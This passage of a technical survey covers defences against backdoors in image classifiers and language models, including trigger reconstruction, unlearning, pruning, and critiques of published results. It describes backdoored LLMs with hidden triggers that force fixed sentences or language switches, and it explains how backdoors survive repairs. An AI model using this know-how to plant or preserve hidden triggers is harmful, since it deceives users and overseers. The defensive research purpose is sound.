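The number of neurons that a method prunes is a poor measure of how many carry the backdoor, because the method may remove harmless neurons and miss redundant ones. Researchers who know the trigger can measure the response of each neuron directly. Trigger-activated change is the average distance between a neuron's activation on an image with the trigger and its activation on the same image without it:

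TACₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖hₖ(x̂ᵢ) − hₖ(xᵢ)‖

Here hₖ is the activation of neuron k (for a channel, its whole map), xᵢ is a clean image and x̂ᵢ is the same image with the trigger. Suppose a layer has four neurons with these average activations, and that each neuron responds in the same way to every image:

| Neuron | Clean images | Triggered images | Trigger-activated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
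| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Fine-pruning would remove neurons A and B first, because both are silent on clean images, and C last. Trigger-activated change identifies A and C. If C pushes the network's answer towards the target class, the backdoor could survive fine-pruning.

A large activation shows only that a neuron reacts to the trigger. A white-square trigger also activates edge detectors in a clean network, so researchers have to prune the neuron to learn whether the backdoor depends on it.

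Computing the measure requires the real trigger, which a defender does not have. The defender can use a reconstructed trigger instead, but it may activate mostly different neurons, as it did in one of Wang and colleagues' Trojan networks.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* uses trigger-activated change to study common attacks, including ones that hide the trigger from human inspectors or make triggered images look ordinary in the network's internal representation. These attacks still leave a few prominent backdoor neurons, but the attack proposed in the paper leaves none.

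### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, offer an explanation of why repairs work on some attacks and fail on others. As in the later theory behind BI-BAU, they treat poisoned training as a sequence of tasks, but they put the backdoor first and the clean task second. Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c the weights after the clean stage. If the network's output changes linearly with its weights, its output on a triggered image x̂ after both stages is

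f(x̂, θ_c) = f(x̂, θ_b) + ∇f(x̂, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

If the clean stage moves the weights at right angles to the gradient for triggered images, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call this orthogonality. To measure it, they compute the angle between the average gradient on a batch of clean images and the average gradient on a batch of triggered ones. They treat about 70° as orthogonal in a deep network.

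Some researchers argue that an orthogonal backdoor has its own sub-network, which pruning can remove. Orthogonality alone does not imply this. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both involve both weights, so setting either weight to zero affects both tasks.

Backdoor neurons that fire strongly respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. If a ReLU neuron has an input of 5, noise of up to 1 in either direction gives outputs between 4 and 6. If the input is 0.5, the same noise gives outputs between 0 and 1.5, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Zhang and colleagues measure this linearity by adding noise to the inputs of the backdoor neurons and scoring how well a straight line fits the change in their outputs, with 1 as a perfect fit. They treat the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered images as the backdoor neurons. Because they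 chose that percentage, the score cannot show how many neurons the backdoor uses.

The table lists the scores of 13 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and the ASR remaining after pruning on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Dynamic uses patches that vary, LIRA learns an invisible trigger, Instagram and DFST restyle the whole image like a photo filter, and Composite uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger.

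| Attack | Angle | Linearity | CIFAR-10, fine-pruning | CIFAR-10, ANP | Traffic signs, fine-pruning | Traffic signs, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 75° | 1.00 | 1.86% | 11.87% | 1.51% | 9.97% |
| Blend | 73° | 1.00 | 5.93% | 14.10% | 4.38% | 18.01% |
| LIRA | 73° | 1.00 | 60.37% | 21.69% | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| ISSBA | 70° | 1.00 | 0.02% | 2.23% | 0.04% | 9.87% |
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 1.51% | 3.80% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
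| Dynamic | 74° | 0.99 | 0.40% | 4.45% | 0.07% | 0.78% |
| Input-aware | 71° | 0.99 | 1.50% | 2.38% | 0.01% | 9.92% |
| Refool | 61° | 0.88 | 99.87% | 94.27% | 74.29% | 92.63% |
| Instagram | 62° | 0.82 | 0.58% | 3.46% | 77.79% | 0.04% |
| WaNet | 65° | 0.82 | 1.86% | 1.74% | 8.57% | 0.08% |
| DFST | 64° | 0.79 | 0.14% | 16.47% | 64.92% | 69.44% |
| SIG | 72° | 0.77 | 79.08% | 0.88% | 59.49% | 86.20% |
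| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 91.27% | 94.90% | 67.14% | 73.39% |

Fine-pruning on traffic signs fits the account best. It left ASR below 5% for all seven attacks with linearity of at least 0.99, and above 59% for five of the other six. However, the linearity scores come from CIFAR-10 networks and may differ on traffic signs. Refool and Composite resisted both methods on both datasets. Composite's angle of 43° is close to the 42° that Zhang and colleagues report for a clean network.

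On CIFAR-10 the link is weaker. Fine-pruning removed Instagram, WaNet and DFST despite their low scores and failed on LIRA despite its high ones. Fine-pruning and ANP also gave different results on SIG, and Wu and Wang found that fine-pruning lowered SIG's ASR to 0.32% on the same dataset and network design. Zhang and colleagues report identical accuracy and ASR for the Trojan attack and WaNet after fine-pruning, so one of those results may be a copying error.

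The account also implies that pruning should reduce accuracy more when the two tasks overlap. On CIFAR-10, ANP reduced accuracy the most on Dynamic, by 11.1 points, and Dynamic has high scores on both measures. On Composite, ANP reduced accuracy by only 2.6 points, but it left the backdoor almost intact.

A fairer test of overlap keeps the trigger and changes the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained networks in which a patch worked only on images of one source class, so the network had to combine the patch with that class's ordinary features. The angle fell from 79° to between 47° and 50°. After fine-pruning, the ASR was 0.98% for the usual backdoor, but 7.23%, 50.12% and 9.10% for three pairs of source and target classes. Overlap did make the backdoor harder to prune, but the angle hardly predicts how much harder, since the three pairs had nearly the same angle and very different ASRs.

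Their bound on how well the backdoor survives clean training loosens as the overlap grows, so clean training should be more likely to weaken an overlapping backdoor. But they also predict that unlearning methods work best on orthogonal attacks, and in their tests NAD, which trains on clean images, left ASR above 93% for both Refool and Composite on CIFAR-10. This mismatch probably arises because the theorem assumes a second stage with clean data only, whereas poisoned images stay in the data throughout ordinary training. A backdoor that survives ordinary training despite overlapping with the clean task may be unusually hard to remove.

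Zhu and colleagues also argue that pruning methods struggle when clean and backdoor features overlap, but they cite Zhang and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence.

### Directions in vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer reads the tokens and adds its output to them. An extra token collects information from the whole image, and the network bases its answer on that token. Because all layers add to the same tokens, a feature can be a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many numbers in the list, rather than a single number.

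Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for such a direction by averaging the difference between a layer's activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images. Like trigger-activated change, this requires the real trigger, but it keeps the sign of each change and treats the whole layer as one vector. If r̂ is that vector scaled to length 1, they change the weight matrices to

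W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

They do this for the layer that creates the tokens and for every matrix that writes into them, so no layer can write anything along r̂. For example, suppose tokens have two numbers, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and a layer would write (3, 1). The part along r̂ has length 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r̂. Deleting either number instead would have left a component along r̂ and removed information unrelated to the backdoor.

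Karayalçin and colleagues applied this to 33 backdoored transformers whose ASR was at least 90%.

| Dataset | Networks | ASR, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 56.4% |

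ASR fell below 5% for every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100, which survived. The backdoor in most of these networks therefore depended on one direction, although removing it meant changing weights in every layer. Karayalçin and colleagues do not present this as a defence, because a defender would not have the trigger.

They also added the direction to the activations of clean images at a single layer. The model assigned 93.7% of the images to the target class when they added it to all tokens, and 67.6% when they added it only to the extra token. The most effective layer depended on the trigger. For fixed patterns such as BadNets and Blend, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, while adding it only to the extra token had little effect until later layers. They infer that early layers detect parts of the trigger separately in different patches, and that later layers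 gather this information in the extra token. For ISSBA this happened around layers 5 and 6 of 12 on all three datasets.

The trace that a backdoor leaves in the weights may also depend on the type of network. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell backdoored ResNet-18 networks from clean ones by their raw weights. The classifiers scored 1.00 for patches, 0.84 for Blend and 0.62 for WaNet, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Karayalçin and colleagues report that a fairly simple test of the weights can detect WaNet in vision transformers.

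Pruning channels may still work in transformers. In *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first train the network on clean images to widen the gap between its scores for the backdoor class and the other classes, then prune the channels associated with the backdoor. They report that this works on convolutional networks and vision transformers with clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set. Because they train the network before pruning it, the result does not show that those channels alone carried the original backdoor.

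## What happens when the true trigger differs from the one unlearned?

Unlearning trains a network against the defender's estimate of the trigger, and that estimate is rarely exact. It can be wrong in several ways:

- The copy has the right form but the wrong shape, size or place. Neural Cleanse, for example, usually returns a compressed version of a patch.
- The trigger is not a patch. It may warp the image, restyle it like a photo filter, or change from image to image.
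- The network has several triggers or target classes, and the defender has found only some of them. The nine white squares in the Neural Cleanse test were such a case.
- The search has found an ordinary adversarial pattern, which leads to the target class without using the backdoor.

### When an imperfect copy is good enough

Unlearning a copy of the trigger weakens the real one only if both work through the same weights. Suppose each neuron in a layer adds its output to the score for "airplane" with a weight of 1. The real trigger raises the outputs of neurons 1 to 4 by 1 each, so it adds 4 to the score. The defender trains against a copy until the copy adds nothing to the score.

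1. If the copy raises neurons 2 to 5, training lowers those four weights to zero. Neuron 1 keeps its weight, so the real trigger still adds 1.
2. If the copy raises neurons 4 to 7, the two triggers share one neuron, and the real trigger still adds 3.
3. If the copy raises neurons 5 to 8, the real trigger still adds 4.

The real trigger works only if its effect outweighs the evidence for the image's true class, so reducing that effect from 4 to 1 may be enough to stop it, even though some of the effect remains.

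In the Neural Cleanse experiments on BadNets networks, the real and reconstructed triggers shared most of their top-ranked neurons, and unlearning the reconstructed trigger lowered the attack success rate nearly as much as unlearning the real one. In the Trojan network with the square trigger, the two shared only about a tenth of their top-ranked neurons, and pruning based on the reconstructed trigger failed. Unlearning the reconstructed trigger worked, but training on clean images alone achieved most of the same reduction.

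The defender's copy of the trigger also has to fool the network before unlearning begins. An image that the network already classifies correctly produces almost no gradient, so training on it changes almost nothing. WaNet and the input-aware attack exploit this by training the network to classify images correctly under random warps and under another image's trigger, respectively. A defender who unlearns a slightly wrong warp may therefore be training on images the network already classifies correctly.

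### Many triggers instead of one

A search for a single trigger stops at one pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) therefore trains generators that produce many working patterns. Unlearning a varied set makes it more likely that some will activate neurons that the real trigger also activates.

Let s(p) measure how well a pattern p works, based on the probability that the backdoored network gives to the target class when p is on clean images. The method sets N levels, βᵢ = i/N, and trains one generator Gᵢ for each level. The generator should produce patterns with s(p) above βᵢ and spread them as evenly as possible over all such patterns. Together, the levels approximate the distribution of working triggers like the steps of a staircase. Each generator turns random noise z into a pattern and minimises

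max(0, βᵢ − s(Gᵢ(z))) − α·I(Gᵢ(z); z′)

The loss has the same form as BAERASER's. If βᵢ is 0.8, a pattern with s = 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, and one with s = 0.9 adds nothing. The term I measures how varied the patterns are, using a second network's estimate of how much a pattern reveals about the noise that produced it. The full staircase is not necessary in practice, and the method uses a few hand-picked levels. It takes patterns from one generator, or from all of them in equal shares.

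BAERASER's experiments therefore partly test the idea. Fine-tuning on the recovered patterns worked against BadNets but left the Trojan trigger effective on more than half of the images. Either the varied patterns missed the Trojan trigger, or the fine-tuning was too weak to remove it. The defender also has to supply the rule for applying a pattern to an image, and if that rule pastes a patch, no generator will produce a trigger that warps the image.

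### Triggers that are not patches

*UNICORN* (2023) widens the rule itself. It describes a triggered image as

x̂ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

where φ is a reversible transformation of the image, m is a mask, t is a pattern, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into an image. If φ changes nothing, this is the patch formula from Neural Cleanse. Other choices of φ can make a complicated trigger simple. Faint stripes, for example, alter almost every pixel but only a few frequencies, so a small mask can describe them after a Fourier transform. The formula still has one mask and one pattern for all images. It fits an input-specific trigger only if some φ makes that trigger the same for every image.

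In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues measured how much the form of the trigger matters. They trained 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each of four attacks on CIFAR-10, along with 20 clean ones, and tested how well five methods could tell them apart. One of the attacks, "filter", restyles the whole image. Four of the methods (ABS, K-arm, DeepInspect and TABOR) reconstruct triggers in the image itself. The fifth, FeatureRE, is their own. Labelling every network clean would score 50%.

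| Method | BadNets | Filter | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95% | 83% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepInspect | 95% | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| TABOR | 93% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| K-arm | 100% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| FeatureRE | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

K-arm detected patch backdoors perfectly but flagged none of the networks with filter backdoors. These are detection results, but they matter for unlearning because a defender whose search finds no trigger has nothing to unlearn.

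### Reconstructing the trigger's features

FeatureRE relies on an observation about the last convolutional layer. A warp or a filter changes different pixels in each image, but the neurons most important to the backdoor have nearly the same activations on most triggered images. The method therefore searches for a fixed pattern in the features. It splits the network into A, which runs from the image to the last convolutional layer, and B, which is the rest. It then looks for a feature mask m and an image transformation T that minimise

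L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y_t), where t = mean of m ⊙ A(T(x))

Here a is the features of clean images and y_t is the suspected target class. The loss is low if overwriting the masked features with t leads to the target class whatever the image shows. T is an image-to-image network, which allows it to imitate warps and filters. Three limits apply to the search:

- ‖T(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁ keeps the transformed image close to the original.
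- std(m ⊙ A(T(x))) ≤ τ₂ keeps the masked features almost the same for all transformed images.
- ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃ keeps the mask small, by default at most 5% of the features.

The search alternates between updating T and updating m. It flags a class if the reconstructed features succeed on more than 80% of images.

The repair reverses the sign of every masked activation and involves no training. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on triggered images and 0 on clean ones, and the final layer multiplies it by 2 when computing the score for "airplane". This changes the neuron's contribution to that score from +10 to −10 on triggered images and leaves it at 0 on clean ones. The table shows the results with ten clean images per class.

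| Dataset and attack | ASR before | ASR, NAD | ASR, I-BAU | ASR, FeatureRE | Clean accuracy, before and after FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, WaNet | 94.52% | 48.21% | 0.22% | 0.63% | 99.22% → 99.20% |
| German traffic signs, WaNet | 99.70% | 62.76% | 0.86% | 0.00% | 99.02% → 98.42% |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 98.98% | 28.23% | 18.22% | 0.29% | 91.30% → 91.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98.17% | 27.52% | 6.84% | 0.04% | 91.84% → 91.79% |
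| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 92.44% | 34.00% | 10.33% | 0.38% | 91.62% → 91.43% |

FeatureRE lowered average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison used ten images per class, or 100 on CIFAR-10, which favours FeatureRE because the original experiments on NAD and I-BAU used thousands. The table does not show how many triggered images return to their correct class. A large negative score for "airplane" stops the model from predicting airplane, but it does not restore the correct label for a triggered image of a cat.

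The method depends on backdoor features being separate from ordinary ones, and an attacker who controls training can make them less separate. Wang and colleagues trained networks with an extra loss that mixes the two, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The extra loss also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%.

### Separating out the ordinary features first

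BTI-DBF, by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, starts from the clean task, which the defender knows, instead of the backdoor. It first looks for a mask m over the features g(x) that minimises

L(f_L(g(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(f_L(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

where f_L is the final part of the network and y is the correct label. The masked features should be enough for the right answer, and the remaining ones should give a wrong answer. The method then searches for a change to each image that moves the remaining features as far as possible and leaves the masked ones where they were. The target class appears in neither step. The defender can fine-tune the network on the resulting images with their correct labels, or strip the pattern from inputs when the network is in use.

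Xu and colleagues argue in the BAN paper that the first step can fail because nothing limits the size of the mask. The mask can fill up with ones, leaving no features for the second term. How likely this is should depend on how active the backdoor features are on clean images.

1. With a mask full of ones, the remainder is empty. If the network then gives each class a probability of 10%, the second loss is 2.30 and the objective is −2.25.
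2. If the backdoor features are slightly active on clean images, moving them to the remainder pushes its answer towards the target class. If the correct class falls to 2%, the second loss is 3.91 and the objective is −3.86, so the search prefers the split.
3. If the backdoor features are silent on clean images, moving them changes neither loss, and the search has no reason to separate them.

BAN's version of the search keeps the mask small, which resolves the third case. Including a silent feature would enlarge the mask without any benefit, so the feature ends up in the remainder, where the trigger search can use it. This is why Xu and colleagues replaced the first step of BTI-DBF with their own.

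Even the original version can work well, since it did better than BI-BAU on Tiny ImageNet.

### Patterns that bypass the backdoor

All these searches need some constraint beyond reaching the target class. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) points out that minimising the target-class loss alone yields adversarial noise instead of the trigger, because the search can reach the class without the backdoor. Its method, SmoothInv, searches on a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over noisy copies of the image. The gradients of such a classifier tend to follow visible features, including the trigger, rather than fine noise.

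The small mask in Neural Cleanse, the shared perturbation in I-BAU and the fixed features in FeatureRE all make ordinary adversarial patterns less likely but do not rule them out.

### Other patterns after the trigger stops working

Even unlearning the exact trigger may not remove the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, reason that a network compresses many different images into similar internal features. If poisoned training ties a region of those features to the target class, patterns other than the attacker's, which they call alternative triggers, should also be able to reach that region.

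Their theoretical case that alternative triggers exist is modest. They assume that a triggered image keeps its wrong label under most tiny changes, which already implies that near-copies of the trigger work. They also show that any perturbation that shifts the features in the same direction as the trigger raises the target class's score. Neither point establishes that a very different pattern can produce that shift, so that claim depends on the experiments.

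They tested ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with BadNets, Blend, WaNet and input-aware backdoors. They used the real trigger to estimate the average direction in which it moves the features just before the final layer. On 100 clean images, moving the features in this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for a faint perturbation of each image that makes the network predict the target class and also moves the features in that direction.

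Unlearning the true trigger, with correct labels, brought its ASR close to guessing for every attack except the input-aware one. Perturbations computed before the repair often still worked afterwards, and a new search on the repaired network again found effective ones. The same happened on CIFAR-10 after BAN and NAD:

| Backdoor in ResNet-18 | ASR of the original trigger after BAN | ASR of the alternatives after BAN | ASR of the original trigger after NAD | ASR of the alternatives after NAD |
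|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues found that clean networks scored about 10% on inputs stamped with the triggers, so most of the original triggers had completely stopped working.

They also unlearned the alternative perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of the unlearned perturbations stayed between 95.73% and 99.28% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet on both ResNet-18 and VGG-19. For the input-aware backdoor, it was 17.76% on ResNet-18 and 75.80% on VGG-19.

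### Would a clean network do any better?

These results show that repaired networks remain easy to fool. Showing that a backdoor remains would also require evidence that clean networks are harder to fool in the same way, but Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a success rate for perturbations fitted to a clean network.

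Perturbations like those Abad and colleagues used would probably push a clean network to the chosen class at a high rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled clean networks on most images with a single perturbation of at most 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Abad and colleagues allowed up to 32 and fitted the perturbation to each image. Reaching one chosen class is harder than causing any error, but the larger limit and the separate fitting make it easier.

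They recognise that a high success rate alone does not prove that a perturbation uses the backdoor, and rely on the feature direction to show that it does. But this is weak evidence because they measured the direction just before the final layer. Any perturbation that makes the network predict "airplane" must move those features towards the region that the final layer classifies as airplane, and the trigger does the same. Some alignment would therefore appear in a clean network too.

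Guiding the search along this direction also made little difference. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and the largest limit, the guided search succeeded on 92.36% to 100% of images, compared with 93.63% to 100% for an ordinary search for the target class. With WaNet, the attacker's own trigger worked on only 60.29% of images, while the fitted perturbations worked on all of them. One would expect this if the perturbations did not need the backdoor, although a better-optimised route through the backdoor could produce the same figures.

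The experiment on unlearning the alternatives is open to the same doubt. Before any repair, ordinary perturbations of at most 8/255 reached the target class in 98.18% of cases for BadNets on CIFAR-10, 99.07% for WaNet and 22.34% for the input-aware backdoor. After unlearning, guided perturbations did so in 97.70%, 99.28% and 17.76% of cases. The before and after figures differ by less than three percentage points in ten of the twelve combinations of attack and dataset on ResNet-18. The figure for the input-aware backdoor is therefore low because the search was already weak before unlearning. The training seems to have changed almost nothing, perhaps because each perturbation suits only one image, so training on it has little effect on how the network handles the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found ordinary adversarial weaknesses hard to remove by training.

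The main text gives the size limit as 32/255 and the appendix gives 8/255 as the default, and the one used for the BAN and NAD results is not stated. If it was 8/255, success rates of 63% to 87% would be harder to dismiss, but they would still need to be compared with a clean network's. It would also help to run the same search towards the other nine classes of the backdoored network. If "cat" were as easy to reach as the target class, the backdoor would not be the explanation.

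When Abad and colleagues searched for small perturbations that caused any wrong answer, rather than the target class specifically, the target was among the least common results. In the WaNet network, it came up for only 1.03% of images. A search for small, untargeted perturbations may therefore miss a backdoor completely. This is relevant to I-BAU and similar methods, although I-BAU searches for one much larger perturbation to use on all images.

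### When the trigger moves to another class

A repair can also change what the trigger does. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) studies this in text classifiers. Gradient ascent on triggered texts labelled with the target class lowers that class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a triggered news story has probabilities of 0.90 for the target class and 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 for the other three. The score of the 0.07 class rises most, whether or not that class is correct, and the trigger may end up causing the model to predict it.

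ASR does not measure such a shift. In a LLaMA-2 sentiment classifier whose trigger was a rare sentence structure, the strongest competing method left 5.96% of negative texts classified as positive, the target class. TICU, the method proposed by Chapagain and colleagues, left 19.96%, so it looks worse by ASR. But TICU's accuracy on all triggered texts was 79.35%, close to the 78.99% of a model retrained on clean data, while the competitor's was 66.89%. The competitor's result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.86 points.

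TICU trains the model to give the same prediction, and to form similar internal features, for a text with and without the trigger. It estimates the trigger from training examples that a clustering tool flags as poisoned, so the defender needs the poisoned data. TICU's success probably depends heavily on the quality of this estimate. On a Mistral model that sorts news by topic, accuracy on triggered texts came within 4.4 points of a retrained model when the trigger was a rare word or a fixed phrase, but the gap was 31.7 points when the trigger was a sentence structure. Chapagain and colleagues did not run TICU with the real trigger, so a poor estimate is only one possible cause of the larger gap.

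### Does unlearning one trigger weaken others?

If backdoors rely on the same mechanisms inside a network, removing a known one might also weaken others the defender has not found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this in six language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two forced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two put the text in upper or lower case.

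Backdoors were removed one at a time, each with 20 training steps on ordinary web text. The trigger for that backdoor appeared in 1% of the samples, followed by the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. All the backdoors survived in a control model trained the same way without triggers.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant, with an average ASR close to 100% after other types of backdoor were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these two rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism, since removing them affected some of the others.

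The Gaperon models are a more realistic case because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. In the larger model, removing either backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later.

To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in each part of the model on triggered text. They then compared this profile with the one produced by removing the affected backdoor directly. The remaining ASR tended to be lower when the two profiles were closer, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.95 across the six models. These correlations explain less than their size suggests. Many of the data points are successive steps of the same training run, in which distance and ASR can fall together. The activations also come from text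 containing the same trigger whose ASR is being measured, so they are likely to change when that trigger stops working. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. For the larger Qwen3 model, it fell from 0.904 to 0.725 when they replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance.

Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing the attacker's too. The main doubt is whether this would work for a different kind of trigger. All eight original triggers were three odd words in a row, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to this particular pair, but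 they tested no other pair with different trigger forms.

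## How much clean data do these methods need?

Most of the repairs described so far used between 500 and 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, but someone who downloads a model may have far fewer. With a small clean set, a repair that changes many weights can overfit, so that it works on those few images but loses accuracy on others. The search for a harmful perturbation also becomes less informative, because a perturbation that makes the model misclassify ten images may not affect images in general the way a trigger does.

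### Few masks or many weights

ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights, so with 500 clean images, ANP fits about ten masks per image, while fine-tuning adjusts some 22,000 weights per image. Wu and Wang repeated their main CIFAR-10 experiments with 5,000 clean images and again with 50. The table gives averages over their six attacks, with a learning rate of 0.01 for fine-tuning.

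| Method | ASR, 5,000 images | ASR, 500 | ASR, 50 | Clean accuracy lost, 5,000 images | Lost, 500 | Lost, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.1% | 12.4% | 43.6% | 6.9 points | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 2.2% | 21.3% | 34.2% | 7.2 points | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| ANP | 1.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.5 points | 1.5 | 6.5 |

With 5,000 images, plain fine-tuning removed these backdoors as well as ANP did, and ANP's only advantage was higher accuracy. With 50 images, fine-tuning left attack success rates of 100% for Blend and 82.58% for BadNets, while ANP still worked but lost 6.5 points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning lost more accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500, and Wu and Wang suspect this is because a network fits 500 images so easily that training soon stops changing it.

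Wu and Wang write that ANP with 50 images always reduced ASR to below 5%, but they report 5.70% for Blend, with a standard deviation of 8.87 over five runs. For BadNets, they report the same ASR and standard deviation with 50 images as with 500, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

### I-BAU with a hundred images

Zeng and colleagues call I-BAU effective with 100 clean images, although it updates every weight and so might be expected to need more data. They base this on one attack, the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10, and one small VGG network. Chai and Chen later ran I-BAU on the same attack with a similar network in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022).

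| Clean images | ASR, Zeng and colleagues | Clean accuracy | ASR, Chai and Chen | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.42% | 83.58% | 8.26% | 83.03% |
| 2,500 | 6.96% | 82.21% | – | – |
| 500 | 5.20% | 80.07% | 7.33% | 82.89% |
| 100 | 4.00% | 76.90% | 30.25% | 81.02% |
| 50 | – | – | 35.06% | 78.33% |

With 100 images, the attack success rate is lower in the first study and accuracy is higher in the second, so the results may simply be different points on the same trade-off. The share of training data that was poisoned also differed, at 20% in the first study and 5% in the second.

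The watermark is one of the easier attacks to remove. On ResNet-18 with 100 images, Chai and Chen found that I-BAU left an ASR of 38.82% for the watermark, but between 70% and 98% for four other attacks. DeepInspect reached an ASR of 1.12% with 100 images, lower than I-BAU's, but lost 15 points of accuracy, compared with 8 for I-BAU. The claim by Zeng and colleagues that every baseline failed with 100 images therefore needs qualification.

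### Adversarial weight masking

Chai and Chen designed adversarial weight masking (AWM) for a clean set with one image per class, which they call "one-shot". For CIFAR-10 that means ten images, which they vary by random flips and crops.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) failed in two settings. With only ten clean images, perturbing the neurons no longer shifted most predictions to the target class, so a neuron's sensitivity to perturbation was little help in finding the backdoor. In a small VGG network with batch normalisation, no pruning threshold gave both a low attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy, because pruning a neuron removed a whole channel.

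AWM therefore gives each weight its own mask and searches for a harmful change to the images instead of the neurons. It trains the masks m to minimise

α·L(f(x; m ⊙ θ), y) + β·max over ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ of L(f(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ), y) + γ‖m‖₁

where θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed, and Δ is one perturbation for all images. The limit τ applies to the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. The last term pushes all masks towards zero, so that weights the clean task does not need become weaker. Each round has three steps:

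1. Set Δ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the loss on the perturbed images, then shrink Δ if it exceeds τ.
3. Take several gradient steps on the masks to lower the whole objective, keeping each between 0 and 1.

AWM's algorithm as printed has the wrong sign in both update rules, so anyone who implements it should follow the objective instead. Its inner problem is the same as I-BAU's except for how it measures the size of the perturbation. In the outer step, AWM can only shrink weights, whereas I-BAU can change them freely.

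Masking single weights does less damage than pruning whole channels. Suppose a channel outputs 2a + b, where a responds to the attacker's yellow square and b to the shape of a wing. Pruning the channel removes both signals. A mask of 0 on the first weight and 1 on the second keeps b, which the network can still use to recognise airplanes. The final masks are also continuous, so the defender does not have to choose a pruning threshold.

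The next table averages Chai and Chen's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over five attacks: BadNets, the Trojan square and watermark, and the invisible ℓ₀ and ℓ₂ patterns. Before repair, ASR averaged 99.5% and clean accuracy 88.2%. Chai and Chen expect an ASR of about 10% from a clean network, evidently because they include triggered images from the target class, and they count a repair as successful if ASR falls below 15%.

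| Clean images | ASR, ANP | ASR, I-BAU | ASR, AWM | Clean accuracy, ANP | Clean accuracy, I-BAU | Clean accuracy, AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
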